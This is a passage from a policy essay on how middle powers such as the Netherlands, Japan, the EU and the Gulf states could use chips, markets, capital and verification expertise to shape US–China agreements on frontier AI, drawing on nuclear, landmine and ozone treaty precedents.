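Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are very unlikely to use their leverage over the chip supply chain against the United States. The first three rely on American protection, and the machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain American parts, which give Washington influence over their sale. So far the Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports to China, largely at American request. These countries' leverage would be more useful to support an agreement that both powers wanted. Inspectors could not keep a register of new chips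 without access to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so those governments could ask for a say in the terms.

The European Union's main asset is its market. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model there and requires developers of the most capable ones to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. A company that earns 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU would comply if doing so cost 5 per cent of its revenue. It would give up the European market if a rule forced a long delay that it expected to cost half of its future revenue. The EU can therefore use access to its market to secure testing and reporting, but probably not a halt to development. Foreign governments may also retaliate. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies.

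Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of capital, and their funds have bought shares in leading American AI companies. But those companies have other investors, and the Gulf's data centres need chips that Washington can refuse to license for export. Talent gives governments even less leverage, since a country can train good researchers but usually can't stop them from moving to California.

Middle powers could also build more of their own capacity. If the United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute, seven times China's share, then China has about 11 per cent and all other countries together have about 15 per cent. These figures are rough, and American companies probably own much of the compute outside the two countries. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of chips that poorer countries could share. These pools could let more countries test models for themselves,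 though they would not produce a rival to the best American models.

The countries that hold these assets would find it hard to act together. If the Netherlands withheld machines while Japan kept selling them, Dutch firms would lose business and the restriction would have less effect. A country can also get better terms from the United States or China by staying out of a coalition. Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish–Norwegian call, which suggests that many governments would rather keep their options open than choose a bloc.

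### Rules that bind only the countries behind

A limit on frontier AI does little if only countries far from the frontier accept it. If those countries capped the size of their training runs, they would lose any chance of catching up, and the most dangerous models would still come from American and Chinese companies. More than 70 countries have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it has the same weakness because none of them has nuclear weapons.

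Supporters of middle-power agreements reply that great powers can join later, or follow some of the rules without joining. Canada led the negotiation of the 1997 treaty against landmines, which the United States, China and Russia never signed. American forces largely stopped using these mines anyway. But this effect was fragile. The United States sent landmines to Ukraine in 2024, and several European countries have begun leaving the treaty. The Montreal Protocol was more durable, partly because countries that stayed outside lost trade. A coalition could copy that method for AI only if it controlled a large enough share of the market.

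Middle powers have had more success in preparing ways to verify agreements. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of scientists to work out how countries could share earthquake data and detect underground nuclear tests. American and Soviet experts took part, although their governments were far from agreeing to a complete ban. The group's work became the basis of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Neither the United States nor China has ratified that treaty, but both host some of its monitoring stations.

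Other countries have similar openings in AI. The US–China incident channel still lacks a definition of an incident, and the Paris signatories have said they see value in aligning how they classify incidents. If they produce a workable definition, Washington and Beijing could use it without signing anything. Inspectors from a third country might also ease the fear that inspection will reveal too much, because they could confirm that a data centre complied with an agreement without telling the rival how the data centre works. Both powers would still have to trust the inspectors to keep secrets.

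The next chance to bring the two powers into this work may be in 2027, when Britain takes over the chair of the G20 from the United States. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to put international AI standards on the agenda. As chair, Britain would write the first draft of any text, though the United States could still block one it disliked.
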